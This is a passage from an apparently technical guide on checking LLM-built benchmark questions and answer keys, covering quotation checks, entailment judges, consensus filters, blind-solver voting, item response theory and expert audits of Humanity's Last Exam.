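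The next check is whether the quoted passage occurs in the document. A search for the exact words often fails on a faithful quotation, because PDF extraction splits words across lines and changes quotation marks. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) therefore cleans up both texts before comparing them, and if they still don't match, compares them again without spaces. Imran and Solanky rejected embedding similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are, because an invented quotation on the right topic could pass. For example, "Enzyme Q contains zinc" would come out close to "enzyme Q contains manganese".

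LLMs may invent quotations, so a pipeline should check them against the source before storing them. When eight models answered questions about papers and quoted their evidence, the matcher found only 70–85% of their quotations in the papers, depending on the model. It may have missed some faithful quotations.

A genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim, or leave out a sentence that limits it. For example, quoting only the first Iowa rule on single-dose containers would leave out such a sentence.

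### Whether the passage supports each claim

To check entailment, the pipeline first splits the question and answer into separate claims. The manganese question contains at least four:

- Strain H12 breaks down toluene with three enzymes.
- Only one of them still works at 90 °C.
- That enzyme is Q.
- Enzyme Q has a manganese ion in its active site.

The question never names enzyme Q, but the answer depends on it, so the list has to include that step.

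A single score for the whole question can hide an unsupported claim. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had an LLM rate each answer from 1 to 10 against its source text. Answers by reasonably large models averaged above 9.5. A benchmark could reach that average and still contain questions in which one of four claims has no support.

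The checker also has to separate support from relevance. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum, citing a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it contradicts the claim by defining the series as an infinite sum. The six LLM judges in that test disagreed about relevance more than twice as often as about factual support, often because a source was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. No model was clearly better at judging factual support, so a cheaper judge may be good enough for that.

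Judges differ more in the kind of mistake they make. Sadeghi and colleagues gave several models 565 claims, each with the abstract of a cited paper, and asked whether the abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't contain enough information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 34% of the claims whose abstracts didn't contain enough information as supported. GPT-5.4 was too cautious and marked 33% of the supported claims as lacking information.

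Suppose 100 of a pipeline's 1,000 claims lack sufficient evidence. At these rates, Sonnet 4.6 would accept 729 of the 900 supported claims and 34 of the 100 unsupported ones, so 4.5% of the accepted claims would lack support. GPT-5.4 would lower that share to 3.3% or less but accept only 558 of the supported claims.

These losses grow when every claim in a question has to pass. Sonnet 4.6 accepted 81% of supported claims. If its mistakes were independent, a sound question with four claims, like the manganese one, would pass only 43% of the time. The builder should therefore look more closely at a rejected claim before deleting the question.

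*DeepSciVerify* checks each claim against the abstract first, and searches the full text only if the abstract doesn't settle it. An overcautious judge does little harm at the first step, because any claim it leaves unsettled goes on to the full-text search. This design scored 86.7, which is roughly the percentage of correct verdicts, and beat the best abstract-only model by 4.5 points. The final test had only 91 claims, so the true score could easily be several points higher or lower.

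Subtle errors are still the hardest for newer models to detect. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations paired with passages. The models identified wrong numbers and reversed findings more easily than claims that were broader than the passage or only partly supported by it. LLMs also tend to make these overly broad claims when they summarise research.

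Letting the models reason before answering raised their average score by 13.0 points when they had to name the type of error, but by only 1.4 points when they had to say whether the citation was correct. A builder who needs only a yes-or-no answer may not need the extra reasoning. People don't fully agree on the error types either. Two annotators who classified 49 faulty citations reached a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

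Researchers created many of these errors by distorting correct citations. A builder can do the same with its own papers to measure how many errors a judge misses in that field, although planted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) used GPT-4o to write supported, unsupported and contradictory claims about long documents, and annotators agreed with the intended label for 97–99% of 540 claims.

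### How AgentHop filters its questions

*AgentHop* combines several of these checks in one pipeline. For each question, an agent gets a starting paper in computer science, called the seed, and four possible answers. The agent has to follow citations from the seed to one or two target papers that contain the answer, sometimes through an intermediate paper called the bridge.

Park and colleagues took 953 seed papers and followed their citations for one or two steps, which gave 17,983 chains. GPT-5.4 rated whether a reader of the seed paper would naturally want to open the paper at the end of the chain. For chains that scored at least 4 out of 5, GPT-5.4 then read the papers, wrote a question and an answer, and quoted the exact supporting passage. This produced 1,651 questions, fewer than one for every ten chains.

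To get three wrong options, the pipeline had GPT-5.4 answer each question from the wrong source: once from the seed, once from a neighbouring paper and once from memory. The prompts never mentioned that its answers would be used as wrong options. This makes the options more natural, but one of them can be correct.

| Automated filter | Questions dropped | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1,651 |
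| The seed paper alone gives the answer | 68 | 1,583 |
| Models with the papers don't converge on the key | 434 | 1,149 |
| Structural fault | 71 | 1,078 |

Human review and a final clean-up reduced the set to 1,011.

Both model filters use GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and deepseek-chat. In the shortcut filter, each model gets the question and the options, and must choose an option using only the seed paper. If the models find the recorded answer this way, the question doesn't need the target paper, so the pipeline drops it. In the consensus filter, each model gets both the seed and target papers, and the pipeline drops the question if the models don't converge on the recorded answer.

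The quality labels on the surviving questions imply that two votes out of three decide each filter. At most one model could find the answer from the seed, and at least two had to choose it when given the target papers. One caption says the consensus filter ran without any papers, which is probably a mistake because the prompt tells the models that they have all the papers they need.

The structural check used code rather than an LLM to look for seeds without references, bridges missing from the citation data, routes that didn't reach the target, and targets without a title or body text. Running this check before the model filters would have saved some of their cost.

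The shortcut filter dropped only 68 questions, which is surprisingly few. If the three models had guessed at random, at least two would have picked the recorded answer about 16% of the time, and the filter would have dropped 258 questions. The number is probably low because one of the wrong options comes from the seed paper. A model allowed to use only that paper will tend to choose that option, even if it could have found the right answer another way.

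Many shortcuts seem to have survived the filter. Without any papers, Gemini 3 Pro answered 73.4% of the final questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models used in the filter, answered 48.5%. Park and colleagues attribute such scores to the models' knowledge of the literature, but that should help most with famous papers, and the strongest models did slightly worse on questions about the most cited ones. The models may also have ruled out options that didn't fit the question, since GPT-5.4, which wrote the wrong options, had to give a definite answer even if the paper it was given didn't address the question.

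### What the consensus filter costs

The consensus filter removed more than a quarter of the questions, far more than any other step. It can catch an answer key that the papers don't support, or an option marked wrong that is actually correct. It also removes sound questions that are hard for the models, and keeps wrong keys when the models make the same mistake.

Suppose each of the three models chooses the recorded answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of them do is

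$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The probabilities in this table are only illustrations.

| Question | Chance that each model chooses the key | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, and easy with the papers | 95% | 99% |
| Sound, but hard even with the papers | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong key, and the papers show the mistake | 10% | 3% |
| Wrong key, and the papers are misleading | 80% | 90% |

The filter works very well when the papers expose the mistake, but less well if the models make the same errors. If all three always gave the same answer, the filter would keep 10% of those questions instead of 3%. The last row is more worrying, because if the pipeline gave all three models only the first Iowa rule, they would probably agree that a pharmacist may keep using an opened ampule for an hour.

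Some of the 434 questions that Park and colleagues describe as having weak keys were probably just hard. Deepseek-chat had one of the three votes on whether a question was answerable, and in the final benchmark it answered only 67–71% of questions correctly after opening the right papers, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 96–97%. The comparison is rough, because an agent can open the right paper and read the wrong section. A builder could give the rejected questions to a stronger model and have a person read those where its answer matches the key.

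### Testing whether every document is needed

The shortcut filter tests only one way to skip a step. For a fuller test, the builder runs a solver with no documents, with the first document only, with each document removed in turn, and with all of them. If removing a document barely changes the solver's score, the question probably doesn't need that document.

Take the longer version of the manganese question:

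> A bacterium from the mud of an Icelandic hot spring breaks down toluene with three enzymes. Only one of the enzymes still works at 90 °C. Which metal ion is in its active site?

Paper C reports where strain H12 came from, paper A identifies enzyme Q, and paper B names the metal. The table shows invented results for 20 attempts under each condition. In the last column, the solver also gets 30 papers about similar bacteria and enzymes.

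| Papers supplied | Correct with these papers alone | Correct with 30 similar papers added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| C only | 2 | 3 |
| A and B (C removed) | 19 | 17 |
| B and C (A removed) | 18 | 4 |
| A and C (B removed) | 2 | 3 |
| All three | 20 | 18 |

The question needs paper A, but removing paper A shows this only if the solver also gets the extra papers. Without them, manganese is the only metal in the supplied text, so the solver can answer without knowing which enzyme the question means. When other papers mention enzymes with zinc and iron, the score without paper A drops to 4.

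Removing paper C makes little difference because the clues about toluene and temperature already identify the strain. The hot spring clue therefore doesn't add a real hop, and the builder should remove it or count the question as having two hops.

This test takes 240 runs for one question, so a builder might start with two or three attempts per condition and repeat only the unclear cases. The builder also learns little from the test if the solver scores well with no documents, because the solver may already know the facts.

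On the open web, a solver may also find the same fact in another document. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) looked at questions that models couldn't answer from memory and for which the search had missed at least one stored source. The models still answered 40–54% of them correctly, perhaps because other pages contained the answer.

Asking an LLM whether each document is necessary takes much less compute than testing whether a solver fails without it, but gives weaker evidence. For *AgentHop*, GPT-5.4 wrote notes on whether the bridge and both targets were needed, and human reviewers still removed six questions in which a paper contributed too little.

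The consensus filter also tested, by accident, whether the models needed the bridges, because it gave them the seed and the targets but no bridge, and they still found the answer. In the 478 questions with a bridge and a single target, the bridge therefore helps the agent reach the target but adds no fact that the models needed. This is fine for a test of following citations, but a builder shouldn't count such bridges as reasoning steps.

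### Starting from the evidence

Some pipelines make these checks easier by choosing the evidence before they finalize the question. *ResearchQA* contains 6,211 questions about 494 papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each question together with its answer and supporting quotations. For each section the answer relies on, the model has to supply up to three alternative quotations, each sufficient on its own. A multi-hop question needs quotations from at least two sections and a sentence explaining how they connect.

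Code can check that the quotations exist and come from two sections, but not that the answer follows from them or that the second section is necessary. Imran and Solanky spot-checked individual questions, but nobody has independently validated a sample.

*IRB* starts from a Wikipedia sentence with a citation, so a person has already written and sourced the claim. If a sentence has several citations, the pipeline splits it so that each claim stays with its own sources. An LLM rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. An LLM then checks whether each cited page explicitly supports the rewritten claim, and the pipeline drops the claim if none of them do. Most failures had technical causes, such as a dead link or evidence in a video, so they don't show that the claim was false.

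The pipeline writes a question only after this. It turns the claim into a small graph of linked facts and hides one item, which becomes the answer. It makes a two-hop question by joining two graphs when the hidden item in one is visible in the other. The whole run produced 1,838 questions for about $18.

Annotators checked 200 of these questions and passed 189. Ten were badly worded or otherwise malformed, mostly because the pipeline lost or mislabelled information when it built the graph, which happens after the source check. Only one had an invalid answer. But the annotators compared answers with the extracted claims, not with the wider literature, so this low rate is little evidence that the claims are true. The audit also provides little evidence about longer chains, because only about 6% of the questions in the released set have two hops.

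*IRB* protects better against invented facts because the claim and its source existed before an LLM handled them. *ResearchQA* makes review easier because it stores the exact words instead of linking to a whole page. A scientific pipeline could combine the two by starting from a sentence in which one paper cites another, checking it against the cited paper and storing the supporting passage. The check would be essential because scientific papers often misquote one another. Do and colleagues expect that their method would need a substantial redesign for scientific papers, where citations serve different purposes.

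### Looking for contrary evidence

Checking whether other literature contradicts the answer takes the most work. *AgentHop*, *ResearchQA* and *IRB* compare answers with the sources they started from, but none searches for contrary papers.

For the manganese question, a search agent should look for the metal in enzyme Q without mentioning manganese, since a search that includes the answer will mostly find pages that support it. The agent should also look for corrections to paper B and for later papers that cite it. An ordinary retrieval tool may filter out some of this evidence. For example, *DeepSciVerify* rejects corrections when it looks for the full text of a paper. That makes sense when the goal is to find the paper itself, but a correction could be the most useful document for checking the question.

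An LLM can then judge whether each document contradicts the answer key, but published accuracy figures are probably too optimistic for this task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 90% of the contradictions in Sadeghi and colleagues' test, but GPT-3.5 had written them by negating the original sentences. Results in real papers often differ because the experiments used different strains or temperatures, so the judge has to work out whether they conflict at all.

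The main limit of source checking is that a passage can entail a false claim. If paper B misinterprets its data and the metal is really iron, the manganese question still passes every check against its sources, and any three competent models that read them will agree on manganese. A search for contrary evidence could find the mistake if someone had published a correction, but if nobody has noticed it, the literature will support the wrong answer.

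## Solving the question again to test the answer

Blind solving can catch some mistakes that source checks miss. A solver answers the question without seeing the recorded answer, and the builder compares the two. For example, a solver that finds its own evidence about enzyme Q may answer iron, and the builder then knows to recheck the recorded answer, manganese.

The test's value depends on what the solver receives. The models in the *AgentHop* consensus filter had to work from the same papers the question-writer used. A solver that does its own search is more independent, though it may find the same misleading page, as AI research tools often did with the ampule slide.

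For a calculation, the solver can be a program. It could recompute the dissociation constant in the vitamin question, but it would take the binding energy of −4.3 kcal/mol as given, so repeating the calculation would not catch an error in that energy.

### How SciResearcher votes on an answer

Zheng and colleagues use blind solving both to produce the answer key and to test it. The computational branch of their pipeline turns a published mathematical model into a question, and that question has no answer until someone does the calculation.

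An agent searches for papers about the seed entity. It scores each candidate from 0 to 10 on how specific the mathematical model is to that paper, how easily a solver could find it, how much computation it takes, and how unlikely an LLM is to have memorised it. A helper agent extracts the equations, variables, units and assumptions from the chosen paper. The pipeline then writes a question with a realistic scenario and input values.

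LLMs write five Python programs to answer the question, and the pipeline runs them all. The table shows what would happen to a question about the volume of a tumour, using invented results in cubic centimetres.

| Results of the five programs | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|
| 62.77 from all five | Discards the question as too easy |
| Errors from all five | Discards it as impossible to run |
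| Five different numbers | Discards it as unstable |
| 62.77 from four, 58.10 from one | Takes 62.77 as the answer |
| 62.77 from three, 58.10 from two | Takes 62.77 as the answer |

An LLM then checks the winning answer, and the pipeline redesigns the question if the answer fails.

The pipeline discards unanimous results, so every question it keeps had at least one solver that gave a different answer or crashed. That is reasonable for training data, where Zheng and colleagues want hard questions. In a benchmark, it would throw out the best-supported answers and keep some that won by three votes to two. A benchmark builder could keep the unanimous questions and measure their difficulty separately, for example by testing models that have to find the equations themselves.

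The builder also has to decide what counts as agreement. Two correct programs that use different numerical methods may return 62.77 and 62.78, which a strict comparison would treat as a disagreement, but a very loose comparison could hide a real mistake. If two programs return 62.77, two return 58.10 and one crashes, there is no majority, and the safest choice is to redesign the question.

### The tumour question

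The tumour question comes from Zheng and colleagues, who use it as their example of the computational branch. A 42-year-old patient has a grade II oligodendroglioma, a type of brain tumour, and takes the drug temozolomide for the first five days of each of three 28-day cycles. The tumour consists of proliferating cells, with volume $P$, and lethally damaged cells, with volume $D$. The drug's concentration in the tumour is $C$. The solver must calculate $P + D$ on day 84, and the answer key is 62.77 cm³.

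According to the question, the tumour follows the "standard" equations for this kind of treatment, with a limit on growth and two effects of the drug. One system that would fit this description is

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \rho P\left(1 - \frac{P+D}{K}\right) - (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)PC$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \alpha_2 PC - \delta D, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = -\lambda C$$

with $C$ jumping by a fixed amount at each dose. Here $\rho$ is the growth rate and $K$ the largest volume the tumour can reach. The drug kills cells outright at a rate set by $\alpha_1$ and damages them at a rate set by $\alpha_2$. Damaged cells disappear at rate $\delta$, and the body clears the drug at rate $\lambda$.

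This system is only an illustration, and the one in the cited paper may differ. A solver using it would need these six values, the starting volume of the tumour and the size of each dose, but the question as printed gives none of them. Another modeller could reasonably assume that damaged cells die only when they try to divide, which would change the equations and the answer.

The item cites a 2019 paper in *PLOS Computational Biology* on chemotherapy schedules for these tumours. A solver is meant to find that paper, so the pipeline hides some of the equations and adds search hints. Because it makes these changes after the vote, the five programs answered a fuller version of the question than the one a model receives. They may have agreed on 62.77 because that version fixed every value. To test the published wording, the builder has to run solvers again on the final text, with web access.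 If they find the right paper and still disagree about the starting volume, the question needs to state that volume.

Voting can't show that the helper agent copied the equations correctly, either. If the agent changed a plus sign to a minus, all five programs would use the wrong equation and could return the same wrong answer.

Zheng and colleagues describe a related failure. When the question-writer repeatedly fails to build a working question from the selected equations, it may use other equations that suit the topic but don't come from the source. In their example, the source is a 2024 paper on a general method for using labelled atoms to work out how fast material flows through a cell's metabolism. The question describes a toy two-pathway network and supplies its own labelling efficiencies. It tells the solver to use the paper's method, but the answer, 0.5833, follows from the supplied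 numbers and simple balance equations that the paper doesn't directly provide.

Five programs could easily all return 0.5833, since the arithmetic may be sound even if an equation doesn't match the paper. Someone has to compare each equation with the paper to find that error. Postgraduate reviewers found weak support more often in the computational questions than in the conceptual ones, so a pipeline that adds a vote still needs the source check.

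### What a vote can correct

Suppose each of five solvers is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.84$$

so the vote is considerably better than any one solver. Now suppose that all the solvers share one misreading on 20% of the questions. On the rest they make independent errors, at a rate that keeps each solver's overall score at 70%.

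| Number of solvers | Correct majority, independent errors | Correct majority, shared misreading on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |

With a shared misreading, no number of solvers can get past 80%.

The benefit of discarding unanimous questions depends on how consistently the solvers make the shared mistake. If all five always make it, the pipeline discards every affected question as too easy. The share of correct keys among the questions it keeps rises from 79% to 97%, though it discards about 61% of all questions. If each solver makes the mistake nine times out of ten, many of the affected questions end in a four-to-one vote for the wrong answer and stay in the set, so the share of correct keys rises only from 79% to 80%.

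Real models share many errors. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models marked about 1,000 short answers and made 154, 159 and 169 errors. All three were wrong on the same 89 answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on only about four. Combining the three models gave 156 errors, two more than the best single model made.

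Models sometimes make the same error because they were trained on the same text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions whose answers changed when officials corrected a published text. All five gave the corrected answer on six questions and the erroneous one on three. On one of those three, about an EU regulation on plastics that touch food, the models all said that a particular test was not mandatory, as in the text first published, but the correction makes it mandatory. If a pipeline had taken its answer key from the uncorrected text, all five models would have agreed with the wrong answer.

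Using models from different developers helps, but each extra model adds less than one independent vote. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as the ratings of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers did.

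Solvers should also work separately, because conferring can make their agreement less reliable. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) tested this on 11,094 medical questions. When agents running on Qwen3-32B conferred, the share of questions they answered unanimously rose from 67.6% to 94.2%, but the share they answered unanimously and wrongly also rose, from 14.8% to 27.0%. The error rate among unanimous answers therefore rose from about 22% to about 29%.

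### When models agree against the key

Blind solving can also point to errors in a benchmark already in use, when many models choose the same answer and it differs from the answer key.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested MMLU this way in a preprint of 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. In 69 cases, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that Yue and Vance could settle, and the models' answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a third option for the other.

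One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

Unanimity was therefore a very reliable sign of a wrong key, but it missed most of the wrong keys that experts had already found. *Are We Done with MMLU?*, an earlier expert review by Gema, Leang and colleagues, had corrected the keys of 85 of the 5,406 questions. All 12 models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those 85, so a builder who relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%. A single model that matches a wrong key is enough to break unanimity. MMLU has been public since 2020, so some models may have memorised its keys in training,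 in which case they weren't answering blind.

Looser rules flag more questions but raise more false alarms. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks containing 48,662 questions. They flagged 1,140 on which most models disagreed with the answer key, and an automated verifier checked 998 of these by searching for evidence. It confirmed that the key was wrong for 238 (23.8%) and judged 653 to be false alarms. The remaining 107 fell into neither group.

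The gap between 23.8% and the 91% or more that Yue and Vance found probably has several causes. Berriche and colleagues required only a majority of their ten models to agree, and several of those models were small. Cybersecurity facts also change often, so models may agree on something that used to be true. Berriche and colleagues stress that the 23.8% is the precision of the flags, meaning the share that turned out to be right. It doesn't measure how many wrong keys remain among the unflagged questions.

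*From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all 12 of its models missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same alternative answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 65 of the 107 answer keys to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous, and found no such fault in the other 42. The 12 models may have shared a mistake on those 42, or Opus 5.5 may have made the same mistake as the question-writer.

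A builder shouldn't change disputed keys automatically. Replacing every disputed key with the models' answer would have worked well on MMLU, but on the cybersecurity benchmarks it would have introduced more errors than it removed.

### Ranking suspicious keys with item response theory

A simple count of disagreements ignores which models disagree. Suppose five weak and five strong models answer two questions, one about ampules and one about manganese. Three weak models and no strong ones match the answer key on the ampule question, while two strong models and no weak ones match it on the manganese question. More models disagree with the key on the manganese question, eight against seven, but the ampule question is much more suspicious because only weak models match its key.

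Item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for human exams, can pick up this pattern. In the version that Land and Bikel use, the chance that a model matches the key is

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weakest models therefore match the key with probability $c$, often by guessing, and the strongest with probability $d$. For a question with a correct key, $d$ should be close to 1.

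Land and Bikel estimate the abilities of 114 models from questions on which better models tend to do better. They then keep those abilities fixed and fit each question twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. When $d = 0$, the formula becomes

$$P = c\,\big(1 - \sigma(a(\theta - b))\big)$$

which falls as ability rises. They compare how well the two curves explain the models' answers:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

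Here $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher when a curve gives more probability to what the models did. A positive $\Delta\ell$ suggests a wrong key.

For the ampule question, a falling curve can give the weak models a 60% chance of matching the key and the strong ones almost none, so $\ell \approx -0.34$. With $d = 1$ the curve can't fall, so the best fit is nearly flat at 30%, which gives $\ell \approx -0.61$. The difference is about +0.27, so the method flags the question. For the manganese question the difference is about −0.16, so the method doesn't flag it, even though more models missed it.

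Of the 200 questions this method ranks as most likely to have a wrong key, 95% do. The share is 91.5% if questions are ranked simply by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, and 73.5% if all models count equally. A builder without results from a hundred models can therefore get most of the benefit by using answers from the strongest few.

These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which labeled each key as right or wrong after reading the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, both the ranking and the labels will contain it. Land and Bikel also treated every key in GPQA Diamond as correct, because judging the answers to its graduate-level science questions takes expertise in the field. The 95% is therefore good evidence for everyday and school-level questions but weak evidence for an expert benchmark.

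The method also works only when models' results differ. Land and Bikel excluded 1,685 questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, and separately examined those that all the models got wrong. A new benchmark with a strict difficulty filter therefore has no pattern to fit until stronger models can solve some of its questions.

Wrong answer keys can help identify models that may have trained on a benchmark. One reward model, which scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the keys, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either way, a builder shouldn't count its agreement as evidence that a key is correct.

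### Models as judges of question quality

Some builders ask models to rate questions as well as solve them. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes data-analysis tasks in three scientific fields. One task is to count how many of 45 genetic markers have become unstable in a tumour, using DNA sequencing data from the tumour and from healthy tissue.

In Kim and colleagues' pipeline, the model that writes a task also tries to solve it three times without seeing the answer. If any attempt succeeds, the pipeline revises the task, for up to ten rounds. It aims for tasks that no attempt solves but that a judge, again the same model, considers to have one clear answer. A wrong answer key would make a task look ideally hard, because correct attempts would count as failures, unless the judge noticed the mistake. Zheng and colleagues instead require a majority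 of solvers to support an answer.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the tasks from 1 to 5 on whether the answer can be verified, whether the task is scientifically useful and whether it is suitable for testing agents. The quality scores are averages over both judges and all three criteria.

| Who wrote the benchmark | Computational biology | Materials science | Clinical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
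| People | 3.18 | 2.54 | 2.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 3.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.28 | 4.06 | 4.02 |

The generated benchmarks won in every field, but the two models that judged them had also written them. Kim and colleagues reply that both judges gave similar rankings, so the result doesn't depend on one model's preferences. This is a fair answer to the charge that each model preferred its own work, since Opus 4.8 rated GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks above its own in all three fields. In two of the fields, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own tasks by a wider margin than Opus 4.8 gave them (0.58 points against 0.12 in computational biology, for example), which could be a mild bias or just a different standard.

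Comparing the two judges can't reveal a bias they share, such as a liking for the detailed way LLMs write instructions. Other work offers mixed evidence on judge bias, and it tested judges that marked responses rather than rated questions. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found no meaningful sign that three model judges favoured answers from their own developers. In *ComplexIF* (2026), one of three judges ranked itself two places higher than the other two ranked it.

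A bigger problem is that the judges saw the question and the data files but not the answer key, so a task with a wrong key could score 5 on every criterion. The criterion about testing agents also rewards planning, tool use and multi-step work, which the pipeline was designed to add. On verifiability alone, the human-written materials benchmark scored 4.76, compared with 3.49 and 3.93 for the generated ones.

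Even the verifiability scores are doubtful. The human-written biology benchmark scored only 2.43, yet GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of it correctly and Claude Opus 5 answered 94%. Models would be unlikely to match the answer keys that often if the questions had no clear answers. The score may be low because verifiability is defined as whether the supplied files are enough to check the answer, and some of the tasks require outside resources.

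The solvers' results are better evidence about the answer keys than the ratings. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 came out after the models that wrote the tasks and did not help write them. On GPT-5.6 Sol's biology tasks, Astra matched 96.0% of the keys and Opus 5 matched 88.7%. Answers have to match exactly, which is hard to do by luck, so most of these keys are probably right. Opus 5 comes from a different developer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes a shared misreading less likely.

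The answer keys for Opus 4.8's biology tasks are less certain, since Astra matched 81.0% of them and Opus 5 matched 72.7%. Kim and colleagues consider Opus 4.8 the more cost-effective writer because its tasks cost less and more solvers fail them. But its biology tasks scored a point lower on verifiability than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so some of the extra difficulty may come from unclear questions or wrong keys. A reviewer with limited time should start with the tasks where Astra and Opus 5 gave the same answer and it differs from the key.

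## Having experts review the questions

A specialist can catch a mistake that all the models share. If every solver trusts paper B, they will all answer manganese, but an enzyme chemist may know that other laboratories failed to reproduce the result. Many builders therefore have experts review their questions. But "expert-reviewed" can mean anything from a minute and a half with one graduate student to several rounds with practising scientists.

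### Five minutes per question

The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had graduate degrees and picked submissions in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its writer improve it. Organisers and reviewers then chose the final set from the questions that had done well. The paper's instructions suggest spending three to five minutes on each question, and reviewers could skip any explanation that would take more than five minutes to verify.

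A reviewer can see in five minutes that a question is vague or open-ended, but can rarely solve a graduate-level problem in that time, or find and read the papers behind an answer. The reviewers therefore mostly checked whether questions followed the guidelines, and had to accept many answer keys without verifying them.

The organisers had a practical reason not to require a full check of every question. About 13,000 questions reached the reviewers, and at 45 minutes each, checking them all once would have taken 9,750 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. But the organisers could have limited the full check to the 2,500 questions they published, which would have taken about 1,900 hours.

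### What FutureHouse found

FutureHouse published its audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and compared each answer and its explanation with the research literature. FutureHouse judged that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers conflicted directly with published evidence. About half had support in the literature, and the verdict on the remaining fifth or so depended on assumptions or opinions. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of 149 questions that its experts and tools had validated, and Zheng and colleagues later tested their search agent on that set.

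FutureHouse's title called the conflicting answers "likely wrong", which goes further than the finding. A published paper can be mistaken or out of date, and some of the exam's answers come from unpublished research. For the snakefly question, the papers FutureHouse cited didn't support the answer key but didn't rule it out.

The margin of error also looks too narrow. FutureHouse describes the 3.7 points as a 95% confidence interval, but they match one standard error for a random sample of 150 questions:

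$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{150}} \approx 0.037$$

If the experts judged about that many, the 95% interval would run from roughly 22% to 36%.

### Why the exam's makers got a lower figure

The exam's organisers had run their own audits before release. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes two, each on 200 questions (300 in the earlier preprint). Students from top US universities fully solved the questions. When they reported an error, they discussed it with the organisers and the question's writer until everyone agreed.

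The organisers used the first audit to find the kinds of question that tended to have errors, such as those that relied on rounded numbers or came from contributors with low acceptance rates. They removed or revised similar questions, then audited a new sample, from which they estimated a 15.4% disagreement rate for the public set.

After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers also reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if a question is counted whenever at least one reviewer disagrees with its answer, a rule the organisers consider close to FutureHouse's method.

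The counting rule would therefore explain seven of the eleven percentage points between 18% and 29%, and chance could easily explain the other four. The two groups also judged answers by different standards. FutureHouse looked for support in published papers, while the organisers accept some answers based on a contributor's own experiments and some multiple-choice answers that are only the most plausible option.

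An invented example shows how much the counting rule matters. Suppose 150 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and three reviewers read each question. Each reviewer independently objects to 80% of the wrong keys and 5% of the correct ones.

| Objections needed | Questions counted as faulty | Wrong keys among them | Correct keys among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 270 | 149 | 121 |
| Two | 141 | 134 | 6 |

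(The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) If one objection is enough to flag a question, the audit reports 27% when the true rate is 15%. If two are required, it reports 14%. On these numbers, the organisers are right that counting a single dissenter's objection exaggerates the problem.

But the example assumes that most reviewers can recognise a wrong key. If spotting the mistake requires knowing an obscure paper, each reviewer might object just 30% of the time. At least one of the three would then object to 66% of the wrong keys, but at least two would object to only 22%, so a majority vote would miss most of them.

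The exam's organisers report several cases in which one reviewer knew of evidence that confirmed the answer, such as a decades-old paper, and the others had missed it. A lone reviewer could just as well know of a paper that refutes the answer, so someone should check the evidence behind even a single objection, whatever the other reviewers thought.

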